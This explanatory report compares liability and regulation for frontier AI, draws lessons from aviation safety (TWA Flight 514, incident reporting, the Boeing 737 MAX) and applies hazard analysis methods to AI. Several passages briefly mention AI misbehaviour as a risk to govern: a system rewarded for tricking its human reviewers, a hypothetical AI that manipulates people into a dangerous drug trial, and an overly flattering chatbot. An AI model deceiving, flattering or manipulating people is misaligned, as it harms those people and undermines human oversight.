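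Whether victims sue depends on whether they can tell what hurt them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved. A victim who does find out may face several companies, including the developer and the firm that adapted the model, and each can blame the others. Other harms, such as election interference, don't involve the injury or property damage that courts usually compensate.

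Other AI errors are easy to trace. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers. The summaries appear under Google's name, so anyone misrepresented in one knows whom to sue.

Developers know far more about their models than regulators do, which favours liability in Shavell's basic model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index of how much major developers disclose. Developers averaged 31% for disclosure about how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosure about their models' effects in use.

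But this knowledge helps only if developers look for risks and judge them soundly, and van der Merwe and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they will. Fear of lawsuits could discourage a company from investigating its model's dangers, because the records would help a plaintiff prove carelessness. And since each company acts on its own estimate of the risk, the companies most eager to release a model may be those that underestimate its dangers. A regulator that receives incident reports from every developer could also know more than any one of them about failures their models share, which would be the situation in Shavell's second version.

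The practical drawbacks of lawsuits and regulation are harder to compare. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can come years or decades after a claim, and that most viable claims end in settlements, which create no new law for other companies to follow. For regulation, Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that it would cost billions of dollars for the US cybersecurity agency to run mandatory incident reporting for ten years.

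On these factors, liability suits a defamatory search summary well and a catastrophic cyberattack badly.

### The case for putting liability first

In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) argue that liability should still be the main tool. They doubt that lawmakers can write sensible technical rules in advance for such a versatile technology. The European Commission's draft AI Act, which was under negotiation when their paper first circulated in 2023, required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". They consider this unrealistic because some information is private or behind a paywall, and facts change after training. The draft also relied on human overseers, who may have too many outputs to check and react too slowly to stop a bad one.

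One proposal would divide liability according to what goes wrong. Suppose a parking garage uses a camera system that reads licence plates. The developer should be responsible for updating the system if the country changes its plates, and the garage should be responsible if a driver gets in with a fake plate. For a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, the developer and the company offering it would share liability when people manipulate it. Both would have to correct unlawful outputs quickly, and the developer couldn't use a contract to pass that duty on.

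Acting only after a failure would work for errors that are easy to spot and undo, such as a false claim about a person. It is less useful when the first failure does the damage, as with an overdose. Kretschmer and colleagues accept that governments may ban some systems outright, but a ban is much more restrictive than a duty to test.

Liability may not increase investment in safety if the company held liable can pass the expense on to its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other firms. Under some assumptions, making the supplier liable only raises its fees, and everyone invests as much in safety as before. In general, liability could raise or lower investment in safety, because it gives companies a reason to invest but leaves them less money to do it with. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025)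 finds that advance rules can also make the final product less safe if they set weak standards and apply only to the firms that adapt a general-purpose model.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil proposes a stronger form of liability. Most victims have to prove negligence, which Weil argues that courts interpret too narrowly. After a car crash, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether it was reasonable to drive such a large car. Similarly, a developer that ran all the usual safety tests would probably escape liability for a scam that someone carried out with its model, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

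Shavell's model gives similar results under negligence, but only because it assumes that a court can identify the right level of care. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is the right test for AI agents if reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

US law already imposes strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, on abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil would add frontier AI development to the list. A developer would then have to pay for foreseeable harm from its model's dangers even if it had been careful, which would give it a reason to delay a release if the best available safeguards weren't good enough.

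Strict liability alone doesn't deal with disasters too large to pay for. Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, the court would make the developer pay for the larger risk as well. Weil imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a dangerous drug trial. Some of them suffer terrible side effects, and the case also shows that the system will deceive people, which might have led to far worse harm.

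The scheme works only if such warning shots are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a developer could pay at most $10 billion and might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. If 1,000 warning shots occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages of $1 billion each would cover the full risk. If only 10 occur, the damages for each would have to be $100 billion, ten times what the developer could pay. Weil accepts this limit and says that if warning shots look unlikely, governments may need to consider requiring approval before release, as they do for drugs.

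Courts might not accept Weil's proposal. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are reluctant to expand the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and usually don't apply this kind of strict liability to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object. The group sees liability as a supplement to regulation. Liability can cover risks that regulators have not yet addressed, and an industry may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Plaintiffs can also use a company's violation of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence. But if the group had to choose one tool, it would probably choose regulation.

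Regulation and lawsuits support each other less if following the rules protects a company from being sued. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes to shield developers from certain claims over users' misuse of their models, to encourage them to join a private oversight scheme. More companies might join, but they would have less reason to do anything the scheme didn't require. In Shavell's example, the $70 standard is high enough only because lawsuits push most parties above it. A shield could also weaken the influence of insurers, who can charge careless companies more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that this influence extends only as far as the liability that insurers cover.

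Lawmakers have since become more interested in liability. The European Commission abandoned a proposed AI liability directive in early 2025, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over reviving such rules. In the US, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. A New Jersey bill would impose strict liability on chatbot providers, according to The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. These are still proposals. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* shows that some lawmakers want both lawsuits and preventive rules. One Democrat published a draft to make suing developers easier the same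 day another published a framework for catastrophic risks.

### Acting before anyone has observed the harm

A lawsuit needs a victim, but some harms that worry supporters of early rules, such as a biological attack planned with AI, have not happened. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

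Shavell's example suggests how precise a regulator has to be. A regulator that thought the average harm was twice the true figure would raise the standard to $93.06, and the average total cost would be $98.06. If it thought the harm was half the true figure, the average total cost would be $99.19. Both costs are still lower than under liability when the injurer has $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued. But the example assumes that care costs little and is very effective, and nobody knows whether that is true of precautions against rare AI disasters.

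The California Report makes a detailed case for acting on evidence other than past harm. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models. The final version, published in June 2025, takes no position on any particular law. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes scientific theory, simulations, comparisons with earlier technologies, and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave. They say that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. But physicists understand nuclear explosions much better than anyone understands how a new AI model will behave, and the report itself says that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

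Tobacco, one of the three main historical cases, is an example of failing to act on harm that doctors had already observed. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and one from 1954 found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed the danger while they told the public that the science was uncertain. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet. A 1998 legal settlement was expected to cost the companies $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years, but it came more than 40 years after the first strong studies. The case is therefore poor evidence about predicting harm, but it does show how late a remedy can come when the law relies on courts.

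Climate change is a better example of prediction. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Independent assessment could have given governments better evidence before much of the damage occurred. But scientists could check those forecasts against well-understood physics, and they have nothing comparable for predicting how future AI systems will behave.

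The third case, the internet, is the weakest. Bommasani and colleagues say that governments missed an early chance to secure it. They cite a 1976 article about 339 computer crimes and the Morris worm of 1988, a student's program that spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, reviewed the draft and called this "really bad history". The internet protocol didn't exist in 1975, and the 1976 article blamed the complexity of operating systems. Regulators could not have known what they would need to secure, and early controls could have protected the telephone monopoly and locked in a clumsy design.

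The criticism is right about the 1970s. The missed opportunity looks obvious mainly to people who know what the internet became, and the same hindsight bias affects judgements about past AI failures. The Internet Governance Project also argues that governments can anticipate problems three or four years ahead at most, so they should respond to problems as they arise. But three or four years is long enough for a rule to be useful if it addresses a failure that developers have already seen in tests. In 2025 the group found no evidence that frontier models had been a "game-changer" for cyberattacks, a conclusion that is much harder to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

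The choice of cases is also biased, because it includes only technologies for which earlier action now looks wise and leaves out feared harms that never arrived. Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies, unlike tobacco and oil companies, publish safety reports and invite outside testing. Bommasani and colleagues reply that they don't mean to suggest AI companies have the same motives.

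Other critics wanted faster action. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, complain that the final version does not discuss liability in any depth, although Harris had reviewed the draft. They compare Newsom's request for a study to the delaying tactics of tobacco and oil companies, and point out that AI scams, fake nude images and discriminatory software were already hurting people. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Although the evidence dilemma is a reason for caution about harms that nobody has observed, it does not excuse ignoring harms that have already occurred.

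### What waiting is worth

*Metis AI* (2026) summarises a 1974 result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. If a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the choice open while waiting for better information has an economic value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

Suppose a precaution against an AI failure costs $30 million, and without it there is a 40% chance of $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $40 million, so taking the precaution now is better than never taking it. But if a year of research would show whether the danger is real, the government could wait and pay for the precaution only if it is, which would lower the expected cost from $30 million to $12 million.

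Now suppose that part of the harm would happen during that year and nobody could undo it. If a fifth of the harm would happen that year, waiting would cost $20 million on average and would still be the better choice. If half would, waiting would cost $32 million, and the government should act at once. It should also do so if the research would settle nothing, because waiting then has no benefit. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about climate policy, where fast learning and slow change can favour waiting, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action.

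Rules can be hard to reverse too. Companies can't recover what they have spent on compliance, and a bad standard may survive because they have built their products around it. A rule that is easy to drop is therefore worth adopting on weaker evidence. Suppose the $30 million precaution consists of three years of testing at $10 million a year. The government could start now and stop after a year if research finds no danger, so the expected cost of acting now falls to $18 million. Acting now then beats waiting if more than 15% of the harm would come in the first year, compared with 45% when the whole $30 million was due at the start. Bommasani and colleagues describe a partly reversible system for US pesticides, in which regulators can grant conditional registrations and re-evaluate products as the science improves.

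A government also learns little by waiting unless somebody collects the evidence. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) argues that the evidence on AI will develop too slowly if policymakers do nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI. In the model, a company can commit, wait or run a small trial first, and a trial is worth running only if it improves what the company can do when it makes the later decision. The California Report's main proposals, such as publishing safety information, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents, could serve as such trials, but they would have to meet the same condition. For example, a duty to report incidents is of little use if no agency has the staff to read the reports or the power to act on them.

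## How does aviation prevent accidents, and how much of that came only after crashes?

Regulators have to approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and airlines, pilots and investigators keep looking for dangers after it enters service. Many of the rules followed fatal crashes, though in the best-documented cases somebody had described the danger beforehand. British regulators developed one important part in advance, in the 1960s, when they worked out how rare a dangerous equipment failure should be while engineers were still developing Concorde.

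### How rare a failure has to be

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs. One of its rules, 14 CFR 25.1309, covers almost all the equipment on a large airliner. The manufacturer must work out how each system could fail and how bad the result would be, then show that the worst failures are the rarest. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to do this, and manufacturers may propose others.

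Aircraft manufacturers assess different failures of the same instrument separately. If the altitude display goes blank, the pilots will notice and use a backup, but if it shows a false height that looks believable, they may fly into a hillside in cloud. The manufacturer has to make the false reading much rarer because it could kill everyone on board.

The table shows the FAA's classes of failure beside the matching levels of DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software.

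| Worst effect of the failure | How often it may happen, at most | Software level | Objectives the developer must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect: inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About once in 1,000 flight hours | D | 26 |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About once in 100,000 hours | C | 62 |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About once in 10 million hours | B | 69 |
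| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About once in a billion hours | A | 71 |

The manufacturer has to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and no such failure may be catastrophic on its own. Safety therefore depends on backups. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. That calculation would not hold if a fire burned through the wiring of both, so manufacturers also have to look for causes that could disable several parts at once.

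The limit of one in a billion comes from Concorde. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They decided that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Nobody could practically check that total, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion hours. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and still uses it.

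The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours applies to each kind of failure separately. Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year. One kind of failure at that limit would happen about once in 333 years across the fleet. If the design had 100 possible catastrophic failures, each at that limit, one would happen about every three years. The British rule came before any Concorde accident, but its numbers depended on the accident record of earlier aircraft.

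DO-178C sets out how carefully developers must write and check code rather than assigning it a failure rate, because software failures are systematic. For the most critical software, developers have to trace the code back to written requirements and test every decision in it. If a program sounds an alarm when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This process provides evidence that developers worked carefully, but it doesn't measure how often the software fails or protect against a bad requirement.

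When nobody can calculate a probability, the FAA can also require particular design features or specific reliability tests instead. It does this for escape equipment because emergency evacuations vary so much that it has found no suitable scenarios for testing the equipment against the usual limits. This is a useful precedent for AI, although engineers understand an escape slide far better than a language model. Everyone knows what the slide is supposed to do, and the hard part is predicting the emergency.

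### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 flew into a mountain while descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. The plane, a Boeing 727, was in working order. All 92 people on board died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found in its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) that the pilots and the controller had misunderstood each other. The pilots expected the controller to tell them about any restriction they needed, while the controller expected them to keep clear of the ground. The controller cleared the flight for its approach 44 nautical miles from the airport without giving a minimum altitude, and the crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet. On the way down, the captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400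 feet for that stretch, but the crew decided that the clearance overrode it. The chart's side view, which showed only the last part of the approach, gave 1,800 feet and no higher limit.

The FAA had known about this confusion for years. The US Air Force asked in 1967 who was responsible for avoiding high ground during such approaches. In 1970 TWA itself warned the FAA in writing that the situation was potentially disastrous. That December the FAA told controllers to guard against the misunderstanding, but it cancelled the notice the following June. On 11 December 1974, ten days after the crash, it told the Air Force clearly what pilots should do.

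A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks before Flight 514. They descended to 1,800 feet too early, landed safely, and realised what they had done when they looked at the chart again. They reported it through an anonymous scheme that United had started that January. The airline contacted the Dulles control tower and showed the approach to several other pilots, who all read the chart correctly. It decided it didn't need to recommend anything to the FAA, and reminded only its own crews.

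The FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a later account of the accident, concludes that the crash might have been avoided if United's findings had gone further. The caution in "might" seems right, because TWA's managers had known about the general problem for four years and the pilots United consulted had not found the chart confusing. But a warning that a crew had just descended too early on this approach to Dulles would have been much more specific than anything TWA had.

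It isn't clear how much the FAA knew about United's near miss. NASA ASRS's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) states that someone notified the FAA, while the NTSB mentions contact only with FAA staff in the Dulles tower. Either way, nobody had a reliable way to get the information from one tower to every other airline.

### Reporting without punishment

Witnesses told the NTSB that pilots and controllers kept quiet about dangers because they feared punishment, and asked for a system that gave immunity to people who reported them. The FAA announced one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), in May 1975 and handed it to NASA to run in August. The FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity. NASA, which can't fine a pilot or take away a licence, collects the reports, removes the names and warns others about the hazards.

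The FAA may not use the reports to punish people, unless they involve an accident or a crime. By 1996, according to NASA ASRS, the system had handled more than 338,000 reports without revealing a reporter's identity and had issued more than 2,500 alerts. These numbers show that people trusted the system, but they don't measure how many crashes it prevented or, as with the AI incident databases, how common any problem is.

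Accident investigation is similarly separate from regulation. The NTSB doesn't write operating standards or certify aircraft, so it has no such decisions of its own to defend. In its report on Flight 514, it listed the FAA's failure to act in time among the causes of the crash. US law also bars lawyers from using the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages, which separates finding the causes of a crash from deciding who pays for it. The board's weakness is that it can only recommend changes, which the FAA can reject.

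### Are aviation rules written after accidents?

People in aviation often say that their rules are written in blood, and several safety changes did follow the crash of Flight 514. The FAA made airlines install ground proximity warning systems, which alert pilots when they are about to hit the ground. It also changed its instructions to pilots and controllers, and a later change to the radar system alerted controllers when an aircraft strayed from its set altitude. The FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* describes how a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people led to changes in air traffic control and the creation of the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was then called.

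The FAA could have learned most of what the crash of Flight 514 taught it about the hazard from its own files. *Review and Analysis of the Effects of Major Aviation Accidents* uses a distinction by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, who notes that some disasters draw attention to a problem that groups were already warning about. Flight 514 was one of these. The Air Force and TWA had already asked for clearer instructions, and engineers had developed a ground warning system, but the willingness to act came only with the crash in December 1974.

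The case therefore supports rules based on near misses and warnings. But as with the alerts before the Hugging Face break-in, nobody has counted the false alarms, so it is hard to say how many rules the FAA would have written if it had acted on every warning of similar quality.

Since 2018, US airlines have had to run their own safety management systems, which are procedures for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the remedy worked. If pilots keep reporting steep, fast approaches at one airport, the airline might change its procedure and then use recorded flight data to see whether the approaches have improved. A named executive is responsible for the whole system. A 2024 rule extended this requirement to charter operators and aircraft manufacturers. The FAA has been slower to organise its own work this way. Its *AVS Workforce Plan* (2026) describes a new office that will take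 over safety management from five separate parts of the agency, with about 200 staff from its aviation safety branch.

### What the safety record can show

Flying has become far safer. In the 1970s, the US had an air disaster every year or so, according to the pilots' association AOPA. From February 2009 to January 2025, US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without a major crash. Worldwide, the International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one per 5.8 million flights.

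It is much harder to say how much of this came from regulation. Engines, navigation, weather forecasts and flight simulators all improved over the same decades, and airlines had commercial reasons to buy better equipment. No country kept the old rules while using the new aircraft, so there is no comparison that would isolate the effect of the rules.

The evidence is better for ground proximity warnings, because they target one kind of accident. The FAA credits them with helping to cut the rate at which working aircraft fly into the ground from one in 3 million flights to less than one in 20 million. Better charts and procedures also helped. The Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’* adds that Honeywell, which makes an improved version, documented 20 incidents in which that version saved an airliner during its first five years. Honeywell had an interest in the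 result, but incidents like these are stronger evidence that the warnings prevent crashes than a falling accident rate is. They only partly support the rule requiring the device, because airlines were using the improved version before the FAA made it compulsory.

A long period without crashes can also hide a growing danger. In January 2025 an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near a Washington-area airport, killing 67 people in what The Republic describes as the deadliest crash on US soil in more than two decades. Investigators later found 85 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near that airport had passed within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Fifty years after Flight 514, the FAA still had not acted in time on existing records of near misses.

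### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The manufacturer had followed a mature system of rules for preventing accidents, and the regulator had approved the aircraft.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a high reading from either could set off the software. On both flights, one sensor gave a false reading. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the software pushed the Indonesian aircraft's nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots fully countered all but the last few of these movements.

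Boeing's engineers had assessed what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. They classed the result as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. If they had classed it as catastrophic, the rules would have prohibited a design in which a single faulty sensor could cause it.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator, but the simulated emergency was easier than the real one. Boeing moved the tail as MCAS would and watched how pilots reacted, without simulating the faulty sensor that could have set MCAS off. In the real flights, the sensor fault also made the captain's control column shake and produced warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to work out which problem to deal with first.

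The pilots' responses varied. On the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, another crew had the same fault, switched off the electric trim that MCAS used, and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have switched it off, but the nose was still too low, and they apparently turned it on again shortly before the crash. Boeing was right that some pilots could cope, which is one reason the danger was easy to underestimate. But the House Transportation Committee describes a warning inside Boeing, a simulator test in which a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic.

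The FAA's guidance had the same gap as Boeing's test. The NTSB pointed out that the guidance let manufacturers assume pilots would respond promptly, without giving clear directions about several alarms going off at once. A manufacturer could therefore follow the guidance and still get the most important assumption wrong.

Boeing employees also did some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement that Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls conflicted. The practical case for delegating is that the company's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA would need a much larger staff to replace them. But their employer wants the approval, so the regulator has to be able to overrule them. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), FAA managers instead overruled their own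 technical experts at Boeing's request. That finding comes from a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority staff. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

Between the two crashes, the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, though it had issued an emergency instruction about the procedure to follow. In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades, assuming that 99 of every 100 crews responded correctly. Relatively few MAX aircraft were in service, so the chance of another crash in the next few months looked small. The second crash happened less than five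 months after the first. The House committee wrote that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety", as Good Morning America reported.

Both the estimate and the original approval depended on assumptions about what pilots would do, and the first crash had already given the FAA reason to doubt those assumptions. The failure was foreseeable by late 2018 on any reasonable definition. The case that Boeing could have foreseen it before the first crash is nearly as strong, since Boeing had identified the hazard and had its own pilot's test result. An FAA official who knew only what Boeing had disclosed would have found it harder to foresee.

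Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and activates only once each time they show the nose too high. In 2020 Congress tightened control over the company employees who do certification work. The same law led the FAA to put more emphasis, in its 2024 guidance, on documenting how systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond. These changes address the weakness in the original analysis fairly directly, but they don't cover every way an aircraft can become dangerous. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts, an error that no analysis of the design would have found.

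### Machine learning on aircraft

Aviation regulators have started to write rules for machine learning before it has caused an airliner crash, but they don't yet know how to certify it for the most critical jobs. When the FAA published its first plan in 2024, it acknowledged that the industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* notes that certification normally relies on a designer who can readily explain every aspect of the system. The developer of a neural network can list its millions of numbers but can't trace each one to a written requirement.

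The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates systems that stop learning before approval from systems that keep learning in service. A system that keeps learning changes after the regulator has examined it, so evidence from before approval gradually stops applying. The FAA wants to begin with uses where a failure would do less damage and build experience from there.

Its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), has gone further towards detailed rules. In November 2025 it proposed standards for AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reports that the standards cover assurance, ethics and human factors, meaning how people and machines work together. EASA planned to propose in 2026 how the general standards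 would apply to particular parts of aviation. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, reports that EASA expects fully autonomous airliners only around 2050, while the FAA gives no dates.

Under EASA's approach, a developer must declare the conditions in which the system will operate and show that it works safely within them. The evidence includes controls on how the developer chose and labelled the training data, tests of whether small disturbances disrupt the system, and monitoring in service. The approach would suit a camera system that recognises runways, because its developer can specify the weather, lighting and distance. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that people use for questions as varied as medicine and tax returns.

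Even aviation has no finished method for certifying AI systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify them confidently.

### What aviation has that AI lacks

Aircraft engineers can calculate how much load a wing will bear and check the answer by bending one until it breaks. AI developers have no comparable theory. This is the most important difference between the two fields, because limits on failure rates like aviation's are of little use without a way to show that a design meets them.

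Aircraft designs also change slowly. The MAX is a modified version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967, and each generation provides a long operating record for the next. AI developers may replace a model within months. They can collect a huge number of conversations in that time, but those records become somewhat less useful when the model changes. The FAA makes manufacturers reassess the safety of a system when they modify it. AI developers could do the same after retraining a model, though they would have to do it much more often.

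Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners, and only a few companies develop frontier AI models, so the two industries differ less in their number of manufacturers than they seem to. A regulator could know all of these companies, but not every firm that builds a product on one of the models, and many failures depend on that product.

AI failures can be easier to correct and investigate than aviation failures. OpenAI began withdrawing an overly flattering version of GPT-4o four days after release, while the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded in the US for 20 months. Developers can also often rerun a failed conversation, whereas crash investigators may have to recover a flight recorder from the sea. This makes learning from failures in use less risky, provided that the harm is small or reversible.

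Aviation and AI are most alike in relying on people to catch a machine's mistakes. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a fault, but it had tested that fault without the alarms that would accompany it. The developer of an AI medicine assistant might similarly assume that patients will check a dose against the packet. The developer could test this assumption without understanding the whole model, by giving people a wrong answer in a safe experiment, with the distractions they would have at home, and counting how many notice.

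## Can engineers' methods for finding hazards be used on AI?

Engineers' methods for finding hazards can be used on an AI system if it has a stated use, though nobody has shown that they find most of its dangers. Since 2024, researchers have tried them on systems ranging from a hiking guide to the coding agents of a frontier AI company. They have found hazards that tests of the model alone would miss.

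A hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system could cause harm. Engineers carry it out before anyone uses the system. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they start with the system's parts and look for ways each could fail. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start with the harm and work back to the decisions that could lead to it. They then use the results in a safety case, which is an argument that the system is safe enough.

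The medicine assistant is a good test of all three. Suppose it consists of a program that looks up medicine labels, a language model that writes the answers and a filter that blocks dangerous ones. The design and the ratings below are made up, but the failures are realistic.

### One part at a time

Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, at first on military equipment, and hospitals now use it for radiotherapy. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* explains that a team from several professions maps every step of the treatment and predicts what could go wrong at each one. The team then rates each failure for how likely it is, how hard it is to detect and how severe its effects would be if nobody detected it.

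For the medicine assistant, the look-up program might return an outdated label. The language model might make up a drug interaction, as *Safety Monitoring of High-Risk Antibiotics Using Artificial Intelligence* reports such models have done. It might also miss a real one, as GPT-4 occasionally did in a study that *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* reviews. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version of FMEA for AI that also covers people and organisations, so the team would add failures such as patients trusting the answers too much or staff not knowing who should deal with a complaint.

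One full row might look like this, with each rating on a scale from 1 to 10. It uses the failure that Kousar and colleagues observed in GPT-4o-mini.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part | Language model |
| Function | Give a dose within the limits on the label |
| Failure mode | Checks the daily total but ignores the single-dose limit |
| Possible cause | The developer's instructions mention only the daily maximum |
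| Effect | The patient takes 2,000 milligrams of paracetamol at once and may injure their liver |
| Severity | 9 |
| Frequency | 4 |
| Difficulty of detection | 7, because few patients will check the packet |
| Product of the ratings | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 |
| Remedy | A program compares every dose with both limits before the patient sees the answer |
| Product after the remedy | 9 × 4 × 2 = 72, because the program catches most of the errors |

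Teams often multiply the severity, frequency and detection ratings and deal with the highest products first, which can put failures in the wrong order. Suppose the assistant very rarely misses a drug interaction that could kill someone, and this failure is rated 10 for severity, 2 for frequency and 9 for detection. It also often omits the advice that a tablet is easier on the stomach with food, which is rated 3, 8 and 8. The products are 180 and 192, so the team would deal with the missing food advice first.

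FMEA's ratings are ranks, not measurements, so multiplying them can mislead. If each point on the frequency scale stands for a tenfold increase, a failure rated 4 is 100 times as common as one rated 2, but the higher rating only doubles the product of the ratings. The FAA's rules for aircraft avoid this by setting a separate limit on frequency for each class of severity. A team using FMEA could similarly treat every failure that might kill someone as urgent, whatever its other ratings.

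Choosing the ratings can also be hard. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which training rewards an AI system for tricking its human reviewers. The paper rates the possible result as catastrophic and the chance as "low but non-zero", which could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion. Language models can suggest ratings, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that their estimates are inconsistent and that people need to check them.

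The row is useful even without the numbers, because it connects a failure to a cause and a remedy. A more serious weakness is that FMEA examines one part at a time. Khlaaf points out that engineers designed it to find defects in components, as one step in a broader analysis, and that it doesn't cover problems caused by how components work together.

### When nothing is broken

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA to deal with accidents that can happen even when every part does its job. Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer disabled a thruster while the craft was still in the air. The software worked as designed, but it was acting on a false indication that the craft had landed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) notes that an AI system might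 also operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard.

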